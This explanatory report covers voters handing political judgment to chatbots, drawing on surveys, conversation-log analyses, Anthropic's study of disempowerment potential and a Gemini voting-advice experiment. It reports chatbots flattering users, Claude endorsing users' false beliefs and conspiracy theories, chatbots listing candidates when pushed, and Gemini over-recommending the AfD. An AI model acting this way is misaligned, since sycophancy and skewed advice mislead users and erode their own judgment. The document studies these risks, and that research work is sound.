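# Delegating political and civic judgment to trusted AI companions

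## What it means to hand political judgment to a chatbot

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to reply in ordinary conversation. About half of American adults use one, according to Pew Research Center figures that NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) cites. Some ask it political questions, such as what a ballot measure would change, which candidate fits their views, or whether a policy is fair. Some ask a chatbot they regard as a friend. Handing over political judgment ranges from trusting a summary of the candidates to letting software speak in a citizen's name.

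### One ballot, four steps

*Who should I vote for?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes Mia Taylor of Los Angeles County, who had dozens of local contests on her 2026 primary ballot. She photographed the ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude declined to answer. Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting. Claude linked to voter guides and described each race. For mayor, she wanted to keep out the Republican Spencer Pratt, and Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman.

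A voter like Taylor can hand her judgment to a chatbot in four steps: she asks for facts, asks for a recommendation, adopts it because the chatbot gave it, and lets the chatbot act for her.

Asking a chatbot only for facts can still hand over some of the judgment, because somebody or something has to choose which facts to include. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) notes that people ask ChatGPT how to register and where to vote. People also ask chatbots to explain ballot measures or summarize court rulings. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore Democrat who appears in an article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, had Claude write bullet points on each candidate, checked some of the links and filled in his ballot. This took him an hour, compared with about 20 hours of research for his previous vote. The economist Downs (1957) pointed out in *An Economic Theory of Political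 Action in a Democracy* that a persuader can sway an uncertain voter just by choosing which true facts to supply. A chatbot can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that current tools probably favor candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find.

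Recommending a candidate or party requires deciding how much each fact matters, and a lot depends on who decides. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies political persuasion by AI, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum to a chatbot and asked which candidates best matched his values. He then checked the picks with friends who knew local politics better. Voting advice applications, an older kind of tool, use a published formula to match a voter's answers on a policy questionnaire to party positions. Atkinson and Saproza (2026) argue in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* that this formula is the main thing a voter loses by switching to a chatbot, because nobody can say with certainty why a language model recommended a particular party to a particular person.

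The New York Times article does not report whether Taylor took the advice on the mayor's race. If she did, it could have been through persuasion or deference. Persuasion is a change of view produced by a conversation, usually through reasons or claims that the user can inspect. Taylor was persuaded if the reply gave reasons why Bass had the better chance of shutting Pratt out, and she looked at the polls and agreed. Deference is adopting a view because the chatbot gave it, without relying on its reasons. Taylor deferred if she voted for Bass because Claude had named Bass, and would have voted for Raman if it had named Raman.

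*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) uses two advisers to illustrate the difference between deferring to someone and being persuaded by their reasons. When a physicist says there are more than four phases of matter, we believe it without checking because physicists know such things. When a friend says a mountain bike is a terrible purchase, we aren't persuaded, since the friend knows little about our taste in bikes. But when the friend points out that the ride to work is five flat, paved miles, we change our minds because we can see the point for ourselves. People are often moved partly by the argument and partly by who made it, which philosophers call partial deference.

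Preemptionism holds that a reliable authority's word should replace a person's own reasons, because someone who mixes in their own weaker judgment will be right less often than someone who just follows the better judge. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this view for AI systems and would count their output as one reason among others. Lange also thinks users should withhold deference when, for instance, the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, or when they have reasons it plausibly missed. Voting seems to be a hard case for preemptionism, because no later event can show that a voter should have preferred one candidate over another, whereas a diagnostic system's record can be checked against later biopsies. Voters also usually have priorities that never came up in the chat, and these are reasons the system missed.

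*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes a lasting form of deference called belief offloading. It has three conditions: the person's belief arises at least partly because of the system's output, the person reasons or acts on it, and it continues to guide them in later situations. Someone who copies a vote from a chat and soon forgets it does not meet the third condition. A citizen who asks a chatbot whether a policy is justified, repeats its framing to friends and ends up holding the position as a settled view meets all three. Because the definition concerns what caused the belief, a person can meet it while feeling that the view is entirely their own. Asking people whether they deferred is therefore a risky way to measure deference.

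Delegation here means letting the chatbot make the choice or carry it out, as when it fills in a ballot guide or writes to an official. Guingrich and colleagues use the same word when the person keeps the final say ("research this; I'll decide"). *Habermolt* (2026) describes a fuller version, a public platform on which AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies another, "digital twins", which are personalized models that each represent one citizen's political preferences and could act as that citizen's assistant or go-between.

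These distinctions are less clear in real cases. Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat facing 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot and asked Claude which candidates were closest to his values. He narrowed the field to two Democrats, asked how to strategize, and finished the whole ballot in under half an hour. He called it the most informed voting he had ever done, and it may have been. But his ballot would look the same whether he had been convinced by Claude's reasons, taken its word, or let it choose.

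### When the chatbot is also a friend

Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours one September evening talking through his ballot with ChatGPT rather than with a friend or relative, NPR notes. He already used it for meal planning and job hunting and called it a significant part of his life. He also called it a people pleaser, which describes sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

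An AI companion is a chatbot that a user treats as a friend, partner or confidant, whether its maker sells it as a companion or as a general assistant. Parasocial attachment is a one-sided emotional bond with a figure that cannot return it as a person would. The term comes from 1950s research on television viewers who felt they knew the presenters. Most companionship probably happens on general assistants, because far more people use them than use companion apps. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that ChatGPT alone had roughly 700 million weekly users by July 2025. A user may therefore ask for dinner ideas, confide in the chatbot and seek advice on a Senate race in the same conversation.

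Johnson's account doesn't show that he is attached to ChatGPT in this sense. For one evening, he gave it a job that a friend might have done. Badouard (2026) imagines a fuller case in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, wondering how many people will ask their chatbot whom to vote for, based on their conversations over the past months, on the morning of 18 April 2027, the first round of the French presidential election. Someone who asks that is relying on a shared history with the chatbot, which need not offer any argument about the candidates.

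### Citizens have always borrowed judgment

Few citizens read every manifesto, so it would be a mistake to compare the chatbot user with one who does. Downs explained why such citizens are rare. In a passage from his 1957 book, reproduced by DBx (2017) on the blog Cafe Hayek, he calls the single vote "lost in a sea of other votes". Studying takes time, yet a voter enjoys good government without it if everyone else votes well, and cannot rescue the result with it if everyone else votes badly.

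Suppose the better candidate's victory is worth $10,000 to a voter, and the chance that one vote decides the election is one in a million. Then knowing which candidate is better is worth $10,000 divided by a million, or one cent. An evening spent reading is worth more than that. Economists call the choice to stay uninformed rational ignorance, and OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections*, a textbook chapter, uses the same reasoning to explain why some people don't vote at all. Political scientists dispute how much of voters' ignorance this explains. It doesn't explain Powers and his 20 hours, and people like him seem to act from duty or interest. Downs thought the whole electorate suffers when all voters skimp on information, because the election no longer reflects what they would want if they knew more.

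Chatbots make answers easier to get, which should lead more people to ask. But they reduce the effort of checking those answers much less, and checking is still worth the same one cent. By Downs's reasoning, people who would never have done the research themselves will mostly not check a chatbot's answer either. Chris Johnson, a Georgia voter who used ChatGPT to find the most libertarian candidate in a primary, said in a New York Times article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer that it felt easier but that he was not sure everything was correct.

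Voters who skip the research still have to choose, and they use shortcuts to do it. The best known is the party label. A voter who knows roughly what a party stands for can guess an unfamiliar candidate's position on most issues. The label doesn't help in a primary, where the candidates share a party, or in a local race where the ballot doesn't list parties. Several voters who spoke to NPR said they turn to chatbots for those down-ballot races, which also get little news coverage.

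The other old shortcut is to rely on another person. In a study of the 1940 American presidential election, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues found that other people had influenced voters more than radio and newspapers had. Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz developed this finding into the two-step flow hypothesis, according to which ideas pass from the media to "opinion leaders", the people in a family, workplace or neighborhood who follow the subject, and from them to everyone who follows it less. In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz reviewed later tests of the hypothesis and judged it largely corroborated, though considerably refined. One refinement was that opinion leaders read a lot but are still influenced mostly by other people. Badouard adds that people align with those close to them because they want to belong.

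Asking a well-informed friend how to vote is nothing new. A chatbot can offer only some of what that friend does.

### What differs with a chatbot

Conversations with a chatbot are private, while other people can argue with a post on social media, and a cousin may object to an uncle's opinion at the table. Zu describes talking with a chatbot as one-to-one and built around a task, where the reward is a usable explanation or draft rather than public recognition. Privacy helps people who are embarrassed by how little they know, but it also means that nobody else hears the advice unless the voter seeks someone out, as Rand did.

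Asking a chatbot for political advice is quick and open to nearly everyone. Many people have no politically informed friend, and voting advice applications, which were meant to fill that gap, have mostly not reached them. The heaviest users of these applications are young, highly educated and already very interested in politics. Atkinson and Saproza expect chatbots to reach more people because they are built into apps that people already use and accept questions in plain language. This is the strongest argument for chatbots, since a voter who would otherwise guess may gain from even a mediocre adviser.

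The most far-reaching difference between chatbots and human opinion leaders is scale. An opinion leader in the 1940s might sway a dozen people, and different leaders would make different mistakes. Most users of language models rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and Guingrich and colleagues warn that an update to one of these could push many people's beliefs in the same direction at once. Downs argued in 1957 that when voters are uninformed and open to persuasion, some people count for more than others because they influence more votes than they cast.

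The same model can answer election questions differently for different people, though. Chatbots tend to mirror the user, as Rand noted in the article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the researchers studying this variation think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias. If mirroring is the main effect, a chatbot will mostly strengthen the views people already hold. Its answers could still lean in the same political direction for everyone, but too slightly for any single user to notice.

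### How to read the experiments

Anecdotes cannot settle how much a chatbot changes anyone's vote, because nobody knows what Siebelink would have done without it. Experiments estimate the effect by randomly assigning people to a treated group, which uses the chatbot, or a control group, which does something else. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party, education and even traits nobody measured, so any later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the chatbot.

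Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a typical example, an AI voter guide built on nonpartisan data from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections. The team tested the guide in 2024 on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred. Those with the guide reported a greater intention to vote, less hostility toward the other party, and candidate choices that better matched their policy preferences. The team preregistered the experiment, recording its plan in advance so that it could not search for a flattering result afterwards.

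The control group did its ordinary research, so the experiment measures what the guide adds to that. The guide would probably have looked better against a control group that read nothing. The guide also drew on a curated database, so its results may not carry over to a general chatbot that pulls from the open web.

Researchers usually report an effect in percentage points. If 60 percent of the control group and 64 percent of the treated group plan to vote, the effect is four percentage points. The relative rise is almost 7 percent, and this larger number sometimes appears in headlines. On a 0–100 scale of support for a candidate, a four-point effect means that the treated group's average is four points higher. This could happen because everyone moved a little or because a few people moved a lot. Sample size limits how small an effect an experiment can detect. With 2,474 people split evenly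 between the two groups, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about four points on a yes-or-no question.

The Stanford result measures whether people said they intended to vote, in a survey minutes after the conversation, rather than whether they voted. Voting happens later and takes effort, and many people who intend to vote don't.

Even if an experiment clearly showed that a chatbot changed people's behavior, it would not show whether the chatbot persuaded them or they deferred to it. To distinguish the two, experimenters have to vary the advice itself. Landes and colleagues gave people the same moral advice labeled as coming from either a language model or a human philosopher. In another study, the model's recommendation came with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. People who weigh reasons should be harder to persuade when the reasons are removed, while those who defer should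 be influenced more by who is giving the advice.

### Three questions

Designs like the one just described can show whether people defer to chatbots on political matters or are persuaded by the arguments and facts, provided the studies use political choices and run long enough to resemble ordinary use.

Whether attachment increases deference is harder to test. Researchers can assign people to use a warm or a businesslike chatbot for some weeks, but they cannot assign people to become attached to it. Those who do become attached may already differ from others in loneliness or trust of technology, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mix those differences with the effect of attachment.

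Experiments on individuals cannot show by themselves whether such deference, if it exists, would shift power away from citizens. That depends on how many people defer, whether the advice leans the same way for all of them, and who controls the model. Even perfectly balanced advice could weaken people's own judgment. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens who outsource the forming of opinions may end up with less coherent preferences and a weaker capacity to reason independently.

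## How often people ask chatbots about politics and let them decide

The effect on a democracy of people deferring to chatbots depends partly on how many do it, but nobody has a good count. Pollsters have asked people whether they consult chatbots about politics, or would. Researchers have also used software to analyze millions of real conversations, but these rarely show how the person voted.

### What people tell pollsters

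The earliest of five useful surveys, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues' *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), questioned eligible British voters in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024. *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), by AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, covers the run-up to the Dutch election of October 2025. The other three are American polls from spring 2026, before the November midterms. The polling company Verasight published *Views on AI in elections* (2026). The newsletter Caucus AI worked with the pollster Change Research on *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, from the newsletter Anchor Change, reports a poll that the newsletter's author ran with the Rainey Center, a policy organization.

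| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, July 2024 | 2,499 eligible voters | Had they, in the last four weeks, asked a chatbot for information or advice on UK current affairs or politics, including the election? | Yes: 32% of chatbot users, 13% of everyone |
| Netherlands, October 2025 | 1,220 citizens | How likely were they to ask ChatGPT or a similar tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues? | 10% likely, 13% maybe, 77% unlikely |
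| US, 6–16 March 2026 (Verasight) | 1,000 adults | How comfortable were they with "using an AI chatbot to help you decide which candidate to vote for"? | 37% comfortable, 63% not |
| US, 6–16 March 2026 (Verasight) | The same 1,000 adults | What were their reasons for using chatbots to inform themselves about politics? | 56% said they never did |
| US, 5–10 May 2026 (Change Research) | 1,892 registered voters | How likely were they to use a chatbot to learn about candidates in 2026? | 15% very or somewhat likely |
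| US, May 2026 (Rainey Center) | Voters | Had they ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter? | 9% yes |

Differences in wording probably explain most of the gap between two of the American figures. In March, 44 percent of adults gave Verasight at least one reason for using chatbots to inform themselves about politics. In May, only 9 percent of voters told the Rainey Center they had ever used AI to help them learn about politics or decide as a voter. Verasight asked people for their reasons and offered "never" as one possible answer, so someone who had once checked a viral claim could choose fact-checking, as 24 percent did. The same person could easily think the Rainey Center's question did not apply to them.

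The British survey has a similar gap between two of its questions. Thirteen percent had asked a chatbot about current affairs or politics, but only 9 percent ticked chatbots on a list of sources they might have used to follow those subjects over the same four weeks. Television was ticked by 54 percent. The first question covers a month and any political issue, so the 13 percent would include a person who asked about immigration rules in mid-June with no thought of the election. Luettgau and colleagues nonetheless describe the 13 percent as people who sought information relevant to their electoral choice in the week before the election.

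Among people who had used chatbots for political information, 89 percent found the replies useful and 87 percent found them accurate. Forty-seven percent thought the chatbot had influenced their perspective, and 40 percent reported an effect on their voting intentions, mostly that it encouraged them to vote. The last two figures are self-reports and could be too high or too low. In separate trials, Luettgau and colleagues found chatbots about as good as internet search at raising political knowledge.

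Looking something up is also very different from asking for a decision, and only the Dutch question and Verasight's question about comfort come close to measuring how often people ask for decisions. AlgoSoc converts its 10 percent into 1.8 million citizens, but that is a tenth of the entire Dutch population, including children, so the number of voters would be lower. On the other hand, AlgoSoc points out that people tend to underreport habits they think others disapprove of.

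In the United States, 37 percent were comfortable with the idea of a chatbot helping them choose. Far fewer planned to use one even in the more limited way Change Research asked about, and 58 percent said they were very unlikely to. In the same poll, 62 percent planned to talk with friends, relatives and colleagues. Younger people are more willing to use chatbots in both countries. In the Netherlands, 17 percent of those aged 18 to 34 were likely to ask for advice, compared with 6 percent of those 55 and older. In Change Research's poll, the figures were 21 percent for voters under 35 and 8 percent for those over 65.

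Caucus AI calls the 15 percent potentially decisive in close races. That would require many of them to have not yet decided how to vote, which the poll gives some reason to doubt. Among voters undecided about which party to support for Congress, 9 percent expected to use a chatbot, compared with 15 percent of Democratic voters and 17 percent of Republican voters. The undecided were less likely to use any source at all. But a committed Democrat may still not know whom to support in a school board race, and a chatbot's advice may have more influence there.

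All of these questions leave out people who read AI-written text without opening a chatbot. In Change Research's poll, 62 percent planned to look up candidates on Google, which puts AI summaries above many of its search results. According to Anchor Change, the British research organization Demos counted AI search services along with chatbots and found that one in five UK adults had used them for information about the 2026 elections.

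Americans voted in the midterms on 3 November 2026, and a month later no pollster appears to have published how many of them used a chatbot. On the eve of the vote, McQue (2026) wrote in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information. This is very likely right, since even 9 percent of voters would be millions of people. The claim doesn't cover what they asked or what they did with the answers.

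Jeremiah Hain, a Los Angeles psychotherapist, had neither the time nor the wish to do his usual research, so he had ChatGPT help him choose candidates for mayor and other offices, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. He said he respected ChatGPT's intelligence, and he posted a TikTok video encouraging other voters to do the same.

Adam Johnson, the West Virginian who went through his ballot with ChatGPT, told it much more about his views. NPR reports that he said he usually votes Republican but switches to a Democrat or a third party when the Republican belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. He also brought up immigration, on which he leans left. ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Hain and Johnson would give the same answer to a pollster who asked whether they had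 consulted a chatbot about politics.

### What people type

Logs of real conversations don't depend on people's memory or on how a survey question is worded. Zu classified 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, dating from 2023 to 2025, and found political content in 3.9 percent of them. This is compatible with the higher survey figures, which are shares of people rather than of conversations. Someone who has a hundred chats in a month, four of them about politics, counts as a political user in a survey even though only 4 percent of their chats are political.

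Zu counted a message as political if it concerned public power or governing, which includes asking how a benefit works or drafting a complaint to an agency. A conversation counted as political if it contained at least one such message. The language model GPT-4.1-mini labeled the messages, and Zu checked its labels against human labels on 3,000 messages. The labels agreed 85 percent of the time, but the human coders rejected 23 percent of the messages that the model had labeled political, so the 3.9 percent figure is probably a little high.

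Very few political conversations concern elections. In WildChat, by far the largest of the three collections, 3.3 percent of conversations are political, and 4.8 percent of those are about elections and voting, which is about one in 600 of all conversations. Policy and legislation account for nearly 19 percent of the political conversations, and government services for another 19 percent.

Of roughly 249,000 political messages, 65 percent sought information or an explanation, 13 percent involved writing, and 12 percent involved processing a document, such as summarizing or translating it. Only 9 percent involved opinion or argument. Zu concludes that chatbots act mainly as go-betweens that help citizens deal with public life, and much less as a new place for public debate.

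Users may still have asked chatbots to decide for them. Zu's categories don't include requests for a recommendation, so "who do I vote for here?" would most likely count as seeking information, as would a question about polling hours. Requests to pick a candidate should therefore fall within the one in 600, which makes that figure a rough upper limit on how often people in these collections made them, but there is no separate count.

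Politics also came up more in long conversations. In WildChat, it appeared in 2.6 percent of conversations with a single user message and 12.4 percent of those with eleven or more. Part of the increase occurs because a longer conversation has more chances to include a political message. Zu attributes the increase to people bringing politics to a chatbot when they have a problem to work through, such as an appeal to revise or a policy to understand.

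Big events change how people talk to chatbots. The Associated Press called the 2024 presidential race for Donald Trump on 6 November. Everyone had known the date of the election for years, but nobody knew the result, so a sudden change in conversations at the moment of the call probably came from the result. To measure the change, Zu fitted this equation to WildChat conversations from shortly before and after the call:

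Y = α + τD + β₁r + β₂Dr + ε

Y is the outcome, such as whether the user takes a position. r is the time since the call (negative before it), D is 0 before the call and 1 after it, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The model fits one straight line to the data before the call and another to the data after it, and τ is the jump from the first line to the second at the moment of the call.

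Among American users, the share of political conversations in which the user took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. Users in other countries, who saw the same news and used the same service, showed no clear change in either. The American increase in taking positions was just as large in political conversations that weren't about the election. The share of conversations about politics also rose, by 3.9 points in the United States and 1.0 elsewhere, though the size of this rise depended on what Zu counted as political.

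When Zu moved the cutoff six hours earlier, into the evening when returns were coming in, the estimates stayed positive, so the effect seems tied to election night as a whole rather than to the exact time used in the equation. Zu analyzed only what users typed, so the jump is not evidence that the replies changed anyone's mind.

None of the three collections is a representative sample of chatbot users. WildChat's users found a public version of ChatGPT on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and agreed to have their conversations released. LMSYS-Chat comes from a site where people compare models, and it ends in August 2023. ShareChat contains only conversations that users chose to make public through a link, and politics appears in 18.7 percent of them, about five times the rate in the other two.

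People who confide in a chatbot are probably the rarest users in these collections, because few would have an intimate conversation on a service that has asked permission to publish it.

### Conversations that could displace a user's judgment

AI companies hold the private conversations that public collections lack. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, analyzed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service. The researchers used language models to read the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones, so they didn't need to see individual conversations themselves.

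The study centers on situational disempowerment, which occurs to the extent that a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The term describes one person in one situation, unlike gradual disempowerment, in which humans as a whole lose influence over the economy, culture and other social systems.

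Sharma and colleagues illustrate three kinds of distortion with the example of someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. In reality distortion, a chatbot might lead her to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. In value judgment distortion, she might know about the species but come away from the conversation believing that economic needs should override the environment, although this isn't what she cares about. In action distortion, she might know the facts and care about the forest but be short of time and ask the chatbot to write her public comment, which then misstates her position. Asking the chatbot to write the comment is delegation, while she could have adopted the view about economic needs through either persuasion or deference.

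Deference alone does not count as disempowerment. If a voter takes Claude's word on the mayor's race and Claude names the candidate who fits her values, her beliefs can still be accurate and her vote expresses what she wants.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads to one of these distortions. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls access to prescription drugs and shapes how patients understand their own health. That position creates the potential for harm even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

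Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. For value judgments, occasionally asking the chatbot's opinion is mild, regularly using it as the judge of right and wrong is moderate, and saying "I only trust your ethical guidance" is severe. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts a rating of moderate as a match even if the human chose mild.

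Severe reality distortion potential was the most common kind of severe potential, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Severe value judgment and action distortion potential were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. In reality distortion cases, Claude tended to agree emphatically with something the user already believed and seldom invented falsehoods. In value judgment cases, users typically asked for a verdict on someone's character or on their own behavior, got one, and rarely pushed back.

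It is hard to say how much of this is political. The nearest category in the main results is "Society & Culture", where roughly 5 percent of conversations had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle and under 1 percent for software development. It covers more than politics, so the 5 percent is not a rate for political advice. In one group of severe cases, Claude passed moral judgment on public figures and institutions, using words like "pathetic" and "monsters", but the group also includes quarrels with neighbors, relatives and business opponents.

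The rating scale would also miss most ballot advice. A voter who asks once for a recommendation but still makes the final decision would probably be rated mild, and the category rates include only moderate and severe cases. The forest example is hypothetical, and the real cases that Sharma and colleagues describe are mostly about love, family, health and money.

The potential for distortion doesn't prove harm, and the researchers looked separately for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and others had sent Claude's words to a partner and then felt "it wasn't me".

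The study found no actual distortion of value judgments in this sample. These numbers are probably too low, because the method only detects distortion that people reveal in the same conversation. It would miss a voter who had adopted a chatbot's political values without noticing.

### Attachment and authority

Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", conditions that are not disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely:

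- authority projection, which means treating the chatbot as a superior guide ("you know better than me");
- attachment, as to a close friend or a romantic partner;
- reliance and dependency, when a person needs the chatbot to function in daily life;
- vulnerability, which covers mental health crises, isolation and major upheavals.

Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300, and severe authority projection was much less common. Disempowerment potential mostly rose with the severity of each factor. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of actual distortion were also more common when the factors were more severe. Authority projection and attachment were most strongly linked to those signs.

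This is weak evidence that people defer more to a chatbot they are attached to. The same model rated the amplifying factors and the potential from the same transcript, and the definitions overlap. A user who types "tell me what to do, you know better than me" raises the scores for both authority projection and handing over decisions. A personal crisis could also cause both the attachment and the eagerness for instructions.

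### Rising rates and satisfied users

The researchers looked for change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps these longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Risky subjects such as relationships became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so the change in subjects doesn't fully explain the increase.

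The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was spread over several months, which a release alone would not explain. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. The people who rate conversations may also have changed. If better models give them fewer obvious errors to complain about, personal conversations will make up a larger share of the conversations they still rate.

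Users gave the flagged conversations more approval than average for all three kinds of potential. Approval was also above average where users had actually adopted a false belief, which suggests they didn't realize it was false. It was well below average where they had acted against their values or taken on a judgment that wasn't theirs, since the evidence for those cases often included regret. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more reserved reply.

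These ratings matter because developers use human preferences to train chatbots. They often use people's choices to train a preference model that scores replies, then train the chatbot to give replies that score highly. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude Opus 4.5 invent 3,600 conversations, in which a user might ask what to do or present a claim for approval, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply.

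Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model picked the best from larger and larger batches of them. As the batches grew, disempowering replies would win more often if the preference model rewarded disempowerment and less often if it penalized it. Their win rate changed little. The preference model favored such replies less than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it did little to filter them out. The grading was also noisy, because the model that judged which replies were disempowering sometimes classified two replies with identical advice differently only because one added "but you know best".

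## How a chatbot arrives at a voting recommendation

Voting advice applications have matched voters to parties since at least the mid-2000s. Their methods are usually public, so studying them is a good way to learn what a recommendation requires and where it can go wrong.

### Matching by formula

A voting advice application asks for the voter's position on a list of policy issues and, in many versions, how important each issue is. It already holds every party's position on the same issues. For Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, one of the most widely used, the parties answer the questions themselves, while other tools can draw on experts. A formula then ranks the parties by congruence, which is how closely a party's positions match the voter's own, weighted by what matters to the voter. Atkinson and Saproza use a standard version:

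congruence with party j = −Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is party j's position on it, and wᵢ is the issue's importance to the voter. The formula multiplies the gap on each issue by wᵢ and adds up the results. The minus sign makes higher scores better, so a party that agrees with the voter on everything scores 0, the maximum.

Take three issues on scales from 1 to 11, where 11 means lower taxes with fewer social services, tighter limits on immigration, and putting economic growth ahead of the climate. The weights run from 1 to 5. This voter cares most about climate change and wants action on it:

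| Issue | Voter | Weight | Party A | Weighted gap for A | Party B | Weighted gap for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 8 | 3 | 9 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Immigration | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 7 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Climate | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Congruence | | | | −14 | | −18 |

The application recommends Party A. If the last two weights are swapped, so that immigration counts 5 and climate 2, Party B wins with a score of −15 to Party A's −20, although the voter hasn't changed their mind about any policy. Without weights the parties tie, because each is five points away from the voter in total.

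A small mistake about a party can also change the result. If the application used the original weights but put Party B at 4 on climate instead of 5, B would score −13 and overtake A. When the positions are public, Party B's rivals can find that mistake and show how it changed the result.

A public formula is still full of choices that somebody made. The designers pick the issues, and they pick the arithmetic. Squaring the gaps, for example, would break the unweighted tie in B's favor, because squaring penalizes A's one large disagreement. The formula also leaves out whether a party can win. Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles voter who asked Claude how to keep Spencer Pratt out of the mayoral runoff, had a question that no congruence score could answer. (Pratt lost, and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that both of the candidates she was choosing between advanced.)

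### What a chatbot does instead

A chatbot produces a voting recommendation the way it produces any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next, and it follows no fixed formula. The parties' positions come from its training data or a web search, and the reply can include considerations the user never mentioned. Companies discourage their chatbots from recommending candidates, but the chatbots often do so when users press them. In a test by NPR, four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pushed, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

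A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can lead to different parties, even though the reply often goes through the issues one at a time, as a formula might. Atkinson and Saproza had Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommend a party to each of 6,022 German voters twice. Eighty-five percent got the same party both times. Gemini recommended some parties more often than others, and the total for each party barely changed between the two rounds.

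### Gemini and the German voters

The 6,022 were real people who said in a survey after the 2025 German federal election that they had voted. Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini their positions on tax, immigration and climate, and how important each issue was to them, in batches of 20 people. They then compared Gemini's picks with the people's actual votes and with the picks of the congruence formula, which used party positions from a survey of political experts.

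Just over half of the voters would have gotten a party that matched their views better by following Gemini. For about a third, Gemini picked the party they had already voted for, and about 12 percent would have gotten a worse match. The average gain was equivalent to moving about one and a half points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. Gemini's pick matched the formula's for just under 70 percent of voters.

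The study measured gains on three issues, so someone who chose the Social Democrats for their pension policy, or because they trusted the local party, may look badly matched despite having voted exactly as they wished. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge this and present the result as a first test. It is also unclear whether Gemini received people's actual votes. Atkinson and Saproza list the votes among the columns they kept in the files, but write elsewhere that Gemini received only preferences and priorities. If it did receive them, they could have biased its recommendations toward what people had already chosen.

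Gemini's distribution of recommendations is more worrying. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of the sample. The formula recommended the party to about 20 percent, and just under 15 percent had voted for it. The far-left Die Linke got under 2 percent of Gemini's recommendations and 5 percent of the formula's.

In most of these mismatches, Gemini chose a neighboring party on the same side of politics as the formula's match. The extra AfD recommendations went overwhelmingly to people the formula had matched with the center-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. When Gemini didn't recommend Die Linke to someone the formula had matched with it, it usually recommended the Social Democrats.

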